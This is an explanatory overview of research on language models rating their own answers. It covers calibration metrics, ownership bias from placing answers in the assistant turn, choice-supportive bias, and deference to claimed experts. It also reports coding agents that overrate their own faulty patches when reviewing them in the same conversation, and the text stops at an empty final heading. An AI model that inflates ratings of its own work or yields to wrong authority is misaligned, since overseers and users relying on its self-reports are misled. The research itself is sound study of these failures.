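# Bias of language models toward their own answers in self-evaluation

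## What does it mean for a language model to evaluate its own answer?

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In self-evaluation, a model judges the correctness or quality of an answer it produced itself, usually because someone has asked it to.

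Developers use such judgments in practice. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) lists systems that use a model's confidence to decide whether to look something up, call a tool or withhold an answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that write a patch and then review it. These uses work only if the rating depends on the quality of the answer and not on who wrote it.

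### From a question to a rating

A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might put 70% of its probability on "Canberra", 25% on "Sydney" and 5% on "Melbourne" (the numbers are invented). Software often samples the answer, drawing it at random in proportion to these probabilities (a "temperature" of one; lower temperatures favour the likelier answers). On average, one run in four then gives "Sydney". The software adds the drawn answer to the context, the text on which the model bases its next prediction. When a person or a script then asks whether the answer is correct, the model predicts again from the original question, the word "Sydney" and the request for a verdict.

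Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured self-evaluation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled an answer from a model, copied it into a new prompt under the label "Proposed Answer", and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. The prompt did not specify who had proposed the answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "True" option. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and most were plain text predictors without chat training.

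The probability the model assigned to "Sydney" in the first step can understate how strongly it favours that answer, because one claim has many wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about presidents, but the model's probability is split between them, so each string's probability can be low even when the model strongly favours the claim. Asking the model whether the answer is true or false gives a single probability for the claim. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the larger models separated their right answers from their wrong ones reasonably well, though they also tended to treat their own samples as more plausible.

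### Whose turn is it?

Chat models receive a conversation divided into turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running such models, explains that the conversation is still one sequence of tokens, in which control tokens typically mark where each speaker's message begins. The user turn holds what the person wrote, and the label on the assistant turn implies that the model wrote the text in it.

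The assistant label marks a position in the transcript and doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the text. Many programming interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the developer's software sends the full conversation every time, and the developer can put any text in it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant turns need not originate from Claude. A researcher can therefore type "Sydney" into the assistant turn and ask the model how sure it is of its answer, although the model never generated "Sydney". The researcher can also paste an answer that the model did generate into the user turn, as if a person had suggested it.

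Prefilling is similar to this trick. The developer writes the opening of the assistant's message and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the supplied text stops just before the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Some models do not support prefilling, and their interface returns an error. The interface for Claude Fable 5.1 is stricter. According to Anthropic's *preserved thinking* documentation, it rejects a request by default if any earlier turn has been changed, unless the developer agrees to lose the affected blocks of recorded reasoning. These restrictions may make experiments with doctored transcripts harder to run on the newest closed models.

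Kadavath and colleagues observe in a footnote that language models typically receive no direct indication of whether they sampled a token or a third party provided it. If a model treats its own text differently, it must be responding to the words themselves or to cues around them, such as the assistant label.

### Measuring confidence

P(True) is calculated from token probabilities, while verbalised confidence is what the model states in words or as a percentage. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between implicit and explicit measures. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use P(True) and two forms of verbalised confidence. The model either gives a percentage or chooses one of seven expressions from "very low" to "very high", which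 they convert to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these methods do not measure the same thing. A bias that is large under one method may therefore be small under another.

Ratings are calibrated when they match the actual share of correct answers: of all the answers rated at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ ratings into $M$ bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of ratings in the bin:

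$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model rates twenty of its answers, and its ratings happen to fall on just three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

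The ECE is 0.14. On average the model's confidence misses its accuracy by 14 percentage points, here always on the side of overconfidence. (The formula takes absolute values, so ECE alone would not reveal the direction.)

Papers calculate ECE differently, so comparing values within a paper is safer than comparing them across papers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the model's confidence in every answer option. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each and, for multiple-choice questions, count only the top option.

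The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each rating $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The twenty ratings above score 0.241, barely ahead of the 0.25 that a model would get by answering "50%" every time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something else, namely whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

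$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example comes to about 0.68.

This difference matters when a model is biased toward its own answers. If the model overrated all its answers equally, adding ten points to every rating in the table, the ECE would rise from 0.14 to 0.24, but the AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change. The shift would not affect someone who only wants to find the model's most doubtful answers, but it would mislead someone who reads "90%" as a 90% chance of being correct. If the extra points go mainly to wrong answers, the AUROC can fall too.

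One more quantity describes the text rather than the rating. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if it gives each a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, since likely tokens are the ones that sampling mostly picks.

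### Asking before and asking after

All of these ratings are retrospective judgments because they come after the answer. A prospective judgment comes before any attempt. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether it can answer a question without the accompanying paragraph. The paper also has a retrospective version, which asks whether a model that answered correctly with the paragraph could have done so without it. That question is about what the model knew, and the answer can be no even though the reply was right.

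*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses prospective judgments on the grounds that they reflect whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can check one already given. With "Sydney" in the context, the model can check that answer but might also be swayed by it.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". To set the targets, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of two thirds. They describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model, but they concede that a model could score well on P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everyone.

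Kale collected both kinds of judgment for the same questions and found that the later one was usually better calibrated, by a modest margin. So producing an answer can inform a rating as well as distort it. Kale calls the later rating a "Judgement-of-Learning". This can be confusing, because research on human memory uses that term for a prediction of one's own future recall, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) uses it in that sense too.

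### Four reasons for a high rating

Suppose a model rates its own answers at 80% on average and another model's answers at 65%. The simplest explanation is that its own answers are better. Khullar and colleagues make this point about self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own outputs, which may occur because the judge is the stronger model. We can only tell how much of the 15-point gap reflects better answers by checking both models' answers against the truth.

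An answer might also count as the model's own because the model actually generated it. Researchers call an answer on-policy if the model that rates it also generated it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. A model that produced "Sydney" because of a mistaken association still has that association when it rates "Sydney". Kadavath and colleagues suspected something similar, that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, where the two are hardest to tell apart. The model can overrate its own answers in this way without favouring them, since it would overrate "Sydney" just as much if someone else had written it. Its own answers just contain more of the mistakes it is prone to.

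Researchers can also vary the implied authorship of an answer without changing the answer itself. The cue can be explicit, such as the sentence "you wrote this", or implicit, such as placing the answer in the assistant turn. Ownership bias, which some papers call self-attribution bias, occurs when a model rates an identical answer higher because it is presented as the model's own.

Finally, a model may favor its own answer because the wording is familiar. If it gives higher ratings to text with low perplexity, its own text will get higher ratings, and so will other text with similarly low perplexity. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues that traces self-preference to this effect.

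Separating the effects of implied author, real author and familiarity takes different experiments. Moving a fixed answer from the user turn to the assistant turn changes the implied author but not the claim, its wording or its real author. Swapping in another model's answer changes the real author, but usually also the wording and often the quality, so a gap found that way is much harder to interpret. Rewording an answer without altering its claim tests the effect of familiarity.

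### When is a higher rating a bias?

The standard is that the same answer to the same question should get the same probability of being correct, whoever supplied it, unless the source carries information. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a source $s$,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid q,a,s)=P(\text{correct}\mid q,a)$$

whenever $s$ adds nothing about correctness to what $q$ and $a$ already reveal.

Sometimes an answer's source is evidence that the answer is right. A person who knows no geography, but knows that a certain model gets 70% of such questions right, should believe that model's answer more than a random guess. A freely sampled answer is also one that the model probably favoured. If the invented probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% are calibrated, then over many questions with this spread, the sampled answers will be right $0.7^2+0.25^2+0.05^2$ of the time, or 55.5%, while candidates picked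 at random from the three cities would be right a third of the time. A model's own answers, as a group, therefore deserve higher ratings than arbitrary candidates.

None of this is a reason to rate "Sydney" higher. If the model can consult its own probabilities when it rates, it should give "Sydney" the same 25% chance of being correct after the draw as before, since the random number that selected it had no connection to Australia. The same applies if a user typed "Sydney" and the model knows nothing about the user.

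People can reasonably disagree about the condition about consulting its own probabilities. The rating is a new prediction from a new prompt and may not recover everything that went into the answer. A model with poor access to its earlier probabilities might do well to treat "I wrote this" as a hint that it had favoured the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that the model trusts an answer in its own turn because it assumes it would otherwise have given a different one. The hint is useful only if the model sampled the answer itself, but in their main experiment the researchers put each of a question's four options, including the wrong ones, into the assistant turn. A gap in that setting is therefore an error about those answers, even if the habit may be useful elsewhere.

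There is also a theoretical reason to expect language models to make too much of their own words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In the recordings, the expert's choice gives the prize away. Now the model has to choose, without the expert's knowledge. It picks box 1 at random, and if it treats this choice as it learned to treat the expert's, its belief that box 1 holds the prize jumps from 1/2 to 1. The correct belief is still 1/2. In their notation, where $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks a choice that the model itself made without knowing $\theta$,

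$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

Human text resembles the recordings because people who name a capital city often know it, so a model trained on such text learns to treat a statement as evidence that it is true. But a statement the model samples itself reflects only the probabilities the model already had. In the same analysis, the mistake is harmless if the prize's location is visible to the model, because treating its own choice as evidence then changes no prediction. By analogy, if a model is already nearly certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, treating "Canberra" in its own turn as confirmation does no harm. The harm should occur on questions where the model was uncertain.

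## Is a model more confident in an answer presented as its own?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for ownership bias by putting the same answer either in the assistant turn of a chat, as if the model had just given it, or in the user turn, below the question. They took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and tested every option as the answer, right or wrong. Each time, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

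The test covered six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), a small and a large one from each of three families. The table shows the rise in average confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the assistant turn instead of the user turn.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
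| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

All eighteen differences are positive and statistically significant, but their sizes are much less consistent. Qwen3 30B has the smallest gap under P(True) and the largest under both verbalised methods, so it makes little sense to call one model more biased than another without naming the method. The larger model of each family has the smaller gap under P(True), but for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 the order reverses when the model states a percentage. Part of the large average gap on the verbal scale may come from the scale's coarseness, since neighbouring labels are about 17 points apart and a shift of one or two labels is enough to produce a gap that large.

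The effect also appears without a list of options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with single answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and MMLU questions without their options. The average gap in confidence ranged from 10.1 to 19.5 points on the maths problems, from 8.0 to 10.9 on TruthfulQA and from 7.5 to 19.6 on open-ended MMLU. On the maths problems, the gap was small for Gemma 3 27B (1.6 to 3.1 points) and Qwen3 30B (0.7 to 8.5). These models' confidence in their verdicts may already have been close to its limit, leaving little room for a label to change it.

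OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, was also more confident on MMLU when the answer appeared in the assistant turn. Its confidence was 7.6 points higher under P(True), 11.2 higher when stated as a percentage and 22.2 higher on the verbal scale. These differences are all smaller than the open-weight averages, but not by enough to treat the bias as specific to small models.

### What happens to calibration

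Moving the answer to the user turn also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). These are the ECE values on MMLU, averaged over the six models. A base model is the text predictor that developers train further to make a chat model. "No turns" means the prompt was plain text without speaker labels.

| Setting | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no turns | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
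| Chat model, no turns | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat model, answer in assistant turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model, answer in user turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Putting the answer in the user turn does better than putting it in the assistant turn, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. Under P(True), this closes about half of the gap between the chat model and its base model, and on the verbal scale the chat model ends up better calibrated than the base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend the user turn as a remedy that needs no retraining. They also say that chat training is the main cause of the poor calibration and that the chat format makes it worse.

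The second row of the table shows that when the prompt has no turns, so that the answer belongs to neither side, the error is much closer to the assistant-turn value than to the user-turn value. The gap between the no-turn and user-turn values accounts for between two thirds and five sixths of the total difference. Chat models may therefore lower their confidence in an answer in the user turn more than they raise it for an answer in their own, in which case the name "ownership bias" would be partly misleading. This is only tentative evidence, because a prompt without turns is unfamiliar to a chat model and ECE is not a measure of confidence. Still, the published gap could come from too much confidence in the model's own answers or from reduced confidence in the user's.

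How much is the gain in calibration worth? Exactly one option in four is correct, so the ratings should average 25%. In fact the four ratings for a question, which exclude one another and should sum to 100%, summed to between 198% and 315% in the assistant turn, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% in the user turn. The average rating was thus far too high in both places. With $\bar p$ for the average rating,

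$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;|\bar p-0.25|$$

and the two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. If ratings are too high nearly everywhere, anything that pushes them down will lower the ECE, whether or not the model has become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that always said "25%" would score a perfect zero.

The numbers fit this worry quite well. Moving the answer to the user turn lowered the average stated percentage by 18.1 points and the ECE by 17.9. On the verbal scale, the drops were 26.8 and 26.1 points. Under P(True), confidence fell by 15.8 points but the ECE by only 9.8. A model that always says "25%" would get a Brier score of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. Even with the answer in the user turn, the average scores for P(True) (0.208) and percentages (0.352) are worse than that, and the verbal scale's (0.181) is barely better.

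A general drop in confidence can't be the whole story, though. The Brier score splits exactly into two parts,

$$\mathrm{BS}=(\bar p-\bar c)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p_i-c_i)$$

where $\bar c$ is the share of correct answers. Adding the same amount to every rating changes the first part and leaves the second alone. The first part can't exceed the square of the ECE, so the published figures put bounds on the second. For Qwen3 4B on the verbal scale it is at most 0.06 in the user turn and at least 0.18 in the assistant turn. For Qwen3 30B the bounds are 0.06 and 0.17. In these two cases the assistant turn did more than lift all ratings together. It also made them much worse guides to the individual answer.

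Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a pattern consistent with this. Many wrong answers that models had rightly rated near zero in the user turn got ratings of up to 60% in the assistant turn. The paper reports only ECE, Brier scores and average confidence. An AUROC for each placement would show directly whether the models' ability to rate correct answers above wrong ones differs between placements.

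### More than the turn changes

The MMLU experiment inserted answers rather than having the model generate them. At most one of a question's four options can be the model's first choice, so at least three quarters of the answers presented as its own were ones it would normally not have chosen. This design is useful for measuring the effect of the label, because the claim and wording stay fixed. It is less useful for measuring how overconfident a deployed model is in the answers it actually gives, since those are more often right and the model may rate them highly whether or not they are presented as its own. Measuring that overconfidence requires on-policy tests, which use answers the model generated itself.

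The two versions also differ in wording. The researchers ask about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version. The assistant version also begins with an instruction to answer a question, while the user version introduces a question "(with answer)". So the measured gap mixes an implicit cue (the turn) with an explicit one (the word "your"). To separate these cues, the researchers could also ask about "the answer" when the option is in the assistant turn and "your answer" when it is in the user turn.

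In the user version, the answer appears under the question like an entry in an answer key, which should if anything make the model trust it more. Nobody claims to believe the answer, so the model has no user opinion to agree with. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, and reason that a sycophantic model would have rated the user's answer higher. The result supports only the weaker claim that putting an answer in the user turn doesn't by itself raise the model's confidence in it.

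*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a paper by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues from the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), provides some evidence about the effect of wording alone. It tests for choice-supportive bias, the habit of seeing an option more favourably after choosing it, which people show when they remember past choices. In the main experiment, one model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. An evaluating model was then told which candidate had won and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5.

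All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or positively. When the researchers changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you", the chosen candidate's average score rose from 2.3 to 3.5 and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8.

About two thirds of that final gap existed before the prompt credited the choice to the model. So most of this bias favours an option simply because it was chosen, and crediting the model with the choice adds to it. That addition is uncertain, because Zhuang and colleagues ran 50 rounds per model and report a standard error of 2.09 for the winner's score under the original wording, which is larger than the rise they attribute to "by you". Their published tests compare the winner with the loser under each wording, but not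 the two wordings with each other.

Another of their experiments tested something closer to a question of fact. Seventeen models chose between pairs of options and then had to say which traits belonged to which option, with the full lists still in the context. Most placed good traits more accurately when the traits belonged to the option they had chosen. Smaller models tended to be more biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. In the candidate task, 284 university-educated people showed a gap of about 4.3 points between chosen and rejected candidates, which was wider than the gap for many of the models.

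### Showing, hiding and disowning a first answer

Tests that use inserted answers or interpretations of character traits differ from the ordinary case, in which a model answers a question, sees its answer and has to decide whether it still holds. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mostly using Gemma 3 12B and questions such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3.

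The model first chose between a and b. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy on other questions. A second prompt then either showed the model's first answer in the model's own turn or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice from a fictional second language model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out, and gave this adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The model then answered again. Unlike a person, who can't forget a first answer on request, the model has no record of it once the researchers remove it from the context.

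Gemma 3 12B switched to the other option in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when the answer was visible. When the advice was blanked out, it never abandoned a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 21 points. The increase was 20 points for Gemma 3 27B and 14 for GPT-4o. The researchers had no access to probabilities for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, but its switching rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1% when its answer was visible.

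Some of the difference in switching is harmless. When the first answer is hidden, the second is a fresh random draw, so many of the switches are noise. Sticking to a visible answer removes that noise and may even be sensible. The 21-point rise in confidence is harder to justify, because seeing its own answer gives the model no new evidence about a town's latitude. However, "confidence" here means the probability of a letter after the words "My final answer is:". It measures how likely the model is to repeat its answer, which is close to, but not the same as, how strongly it believes the answer is correct.

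Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was merely repeating the answer it was shown. They gave it the trivial task of saying which of two numbers was even, and presented the wrong number as its own earlier answer. The model corrected that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with switching 8.8% of the time when its real answer was visible. So it doesn't copy blindly. But the model is fully confident of the right answer in this task, so the experiment can't rule out that it relies on copying when its confidence is low, as it was for the towns.

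Another control tested whether the effect arises because any text in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. The researchers invented 400 towns, listed all their latitudes in the prompt and asked the model about them. This put the relevant facts in the context too, but the model still switched answers much less often when its own answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

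In the most informative variation, the prompt said that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The switching rate was 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. According to the published prompts, only the user's second message changed, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant turn. If so, a one-sentence disclaimer was enough to cancel whatever effect the assistant label had. However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the named author.

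### Does the model assume that it must have been sure?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that the model treats its own answer as a sign of earlier confidence, which they call a form of self-consistency. Kumaran and colleagues propose a very similar explanation, in which a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it.

The six chat models chose the right answer to about 73% of the MMLU questions, 48 points above chance. If a model could use only this record to judge an answer, a rise in confidence of 16 to 27 points for its own answer would be modest. But it can also read the question and evaluate each option.

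The effect disappears when the answer is attributed to another author, which supports this explanation, since another author's answer should not be evidence of the model's own earlier confidence. But other explanations predict the same result. Chat training might teach a model to play an assistant that stands by its replies, without inferring anything about its earlier confidence. An experiment could distinguish the two by presenting the answer as the model's own but adding that a random process picked it. The effect should then disappear if it comes from an inference about earlier confidence, but might remain if the model has only learned to stand by its replies.

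*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes this second possibility more plausible, at least for verbalised confidence. Kumaran had four models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later he showed each model its answer and let it choose between passing the answer on to a user and replying "I don't know". Ratings on a ten-label scale predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For the calibrated probability of the answer itself, the median difference was only 0.018.

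The ratings could predict whether the model commits to an answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct, even if they were only estimates of correctness, because the model might withhold any answer rated below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything they shared with the answer probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would commit to the answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

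If stated confidence partly measures readiness to stand behind an answer, it should depend strongly on whose answer it is. That would fit the larger average gaps that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for percentages and verbal labels than for P(True). The link is a conjecture, because Kumaran didn't vary whose answer it was and his answer probability is not the same measure as P(True). Not all the models in the table above follow the pattern, since Llama 3.1 70B shifts most under P(True).

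### The same models give way to others

These findings may seem odd because chatbots have a reputation for giving in to other people's views, which some evidence also supports. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question first without comment and then with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X". Option X was wrong, and it stayed the same whichever source the sentence named. The models answered with a single letter and without step-by-step reasoning.

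The measure includes only questions that the model had answered correctly when nobody commented. The models switched to the wrong option on 41.1% of these questions when told that an expert had chosen it, and on 12.5% when told that "most people" had. Every model switched most often for the expert, but the rates ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma. When the choice was attributed to "another AI assistant", Claude switched in 1.3% of cases and Qwen in 18.1%.

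These figures show that the answers are unstable, but it is less clear that changing them is a mistake. Without any comment, the models were right only 49.2% of the time, so following a real expert would often be better. When the sentence named the correct option as the expert's choice, 84.9% of the valid answers were correct. Some of the original right answers must also have been lucky guesses, which a model should give up easily. Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results don't show when deference is rational, and they don't report how often the models switch to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence.

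Gemma's response to a source's stated reliability was at least in the right direction. It followed the source in 1.3% of cases when the source was "correct 20% of the time" and in 58.6% at 90%. Qwen followed the source in 27.3% of cases at 20% and in 25.9% at 90%, so it reacted to the presence of a source but ignored its stated reliability.

The change-of-mind experiment allows a stricter test because it has an exact standard. Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its first answer and an independent adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other of two options. By Bayes' rule the confidence should become

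$$c'=\frac{c\,(1-r)}{c\,(1-r)+(1-c)\,r}$$

A model that is 80% sure and hears a contrary opinion from an adviser with 70% accuracy should drop to 63% confidence and keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would take it to about 37%, and the model would change its answer. Agreeing advice had close to the right weight, with a ratio of 1.1. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should have no effect, but the model still switched more often than not when its confidence was below 77%.

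### How both can happen

The experiments on ownership and on deference mostly vary different things. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare the same answer in two places, without a rival opinion. Ravikiran and Vohra introduce a rival opinion but leave the model's earlier answer out of the context, so the model sees no answer presented as its own. A model can therefore overrate answers presented as its own and also give too much weight to contradiction.

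Kumaran and colleagues tested every combination of the two factors and found both effects. The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the value given by Bayes' rule.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and no visible answer, the model's confidence is almost exactly right. Showing the answer makes it overconfident, and opposing advice makes it underconfident. When both are present, these errors offset each other, so the net error is smaller than either alone. In Gemma 3 27B they cancel almost perfectly (+0.01), which could be mistaken for good judgment. In GPT-4o the advice has the larger effect, leaving the model underconfident (−0.25). GPT-4o gives up a visible answer in 83.8% of cases when the adviser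 disagrees, but in only 0.7% when there is no advice.

Kumaran and colleagues summarised this in a regression. Up to a logistic transformation, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, the final confidence is a sum:

$$\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\text{initial confidence}+\beta_2\cdot\text{advice}+\beta_3\cdot\text{answer shown}$$

The version that fitted best gave opposing and agreeing advice separate weights. The weights estimated for Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions also closely predicted its confidence on maths problems. A model can be overconfident through one term and underconfident through another, which would be impossible if a single trait ran from stubborn to compliant.

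It is less certain why models defer. Kumaran and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people like, which may teach models to yield. They didn't test models trained without it. They also point out that ordinary sycophancy should make models overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but these models didn't overweight agreement.

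The two effects may still be related, since in both the model changes its estimate according to who supposedly gave the answer, and by more than that information justifies. An assistant label suggests that whoever gave the answer had reasons for it, and the word "expert" suggests better reasons. If an answer is moved into the user turn to get a more sober rating, its source should therefore stay anonymous, because crediting it to an expert could easily inflate the rating again.

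## Does it matter whether the model wrote the answer or is only led to think so?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had not written the answer presented as its own. In ordinary use, the model usually has written it, and this might strengthen or weaken the bias. To test this, researchers have to vary the real author and the implied author separately, which gives four situations.

| | Presented as the model's own | Presented as someone else's |
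|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it | The model reviews its answer in the same conversation | The model's answer reappears in a user turn or a new conversation |
| Someone else wrote it | A researcher types the answer into the assistant turn | The model reviews another author's answer |

Let $r_{w,p}$ be the average rating of answers that $w$ wrote and that the prompt presents as the work of $p$. The presentation can have one effect on the model's own answers and another on everyone else's:

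$$L_{\text{own}}=r_{\text{own},\text{own}}-r_{\text{own},\text{other}}\qquad L_{\text{other}}=r_{\text{other},\text{own}}-r_{\text{other},\text{other}}$$

Each difference compares identical answers, so answer quality can't explain it. If the model responds only to how the answer is presented, the two differences will be equal. If having written the answer matters as well, $L_{\text{own}}$ will be larger.

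### Rating its own code

Khullar and colleagues varied both whether a model wrote an answer and whether it was led to think so. They asked models to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems that users reported in open-source software, and to rate the patches for correctness out of 10. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but faulty patches would be common. They then used the software's own tests to check which patches worked. They report testing ten models but list eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.

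Each model rated patches in three formats. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in the user turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the model misordered about one in a hundred pairs of working and faulty patches in the new conversation, and about one in nine in the same-turn format.

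Raising every rating by the same amount wouldn't lower the AUROC, so the ratings of faulty patches must have risen more than those of working ones. A plot of the ratings for GPT-5's code shows this pattern. The model probably didn't make these errors out of ignorance, since it separated the same faulty and working patches almost perfectly in a new conversation.

When another model had written the patch, however, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that implied the judge was its author. Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches and compared average ratings between the baseline and previous-turn formats. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own code, and often rose little or not at all when it rated another model's. In the notation above, $L_{\text{own}}$ was clearly positive and $L_{\text{other}}$ was often close to zero, so implied authorship alone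 was usually not enough to raise ratings much.

The paper is unclear about which model the AUROC values describe. According to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the off-policy ratings of that code, but the main text treats Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both cases. If the caption is right, the difference between 0.99 and 0.89 may reflect the change of judge as well as the change in authorship. The comparison across all pairs of models doesn't have this problem, and its result is in the same direction.

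Khullar and colleagues then tested whether telling a model that it wrote the code has the same effect as placing the code in an assistant turn. They put the code in the user turn of a new conversation and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For a given model, the average ratings under these prompts typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Implying authorship through the assistant turn changed the ratings of on-policy code much more. In this test, the models rated how harmful patches with security flaws were, so the results don't show how an explicit statement of authorship would affect ratings of correctness.

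### Choosing from options that someone else wrote

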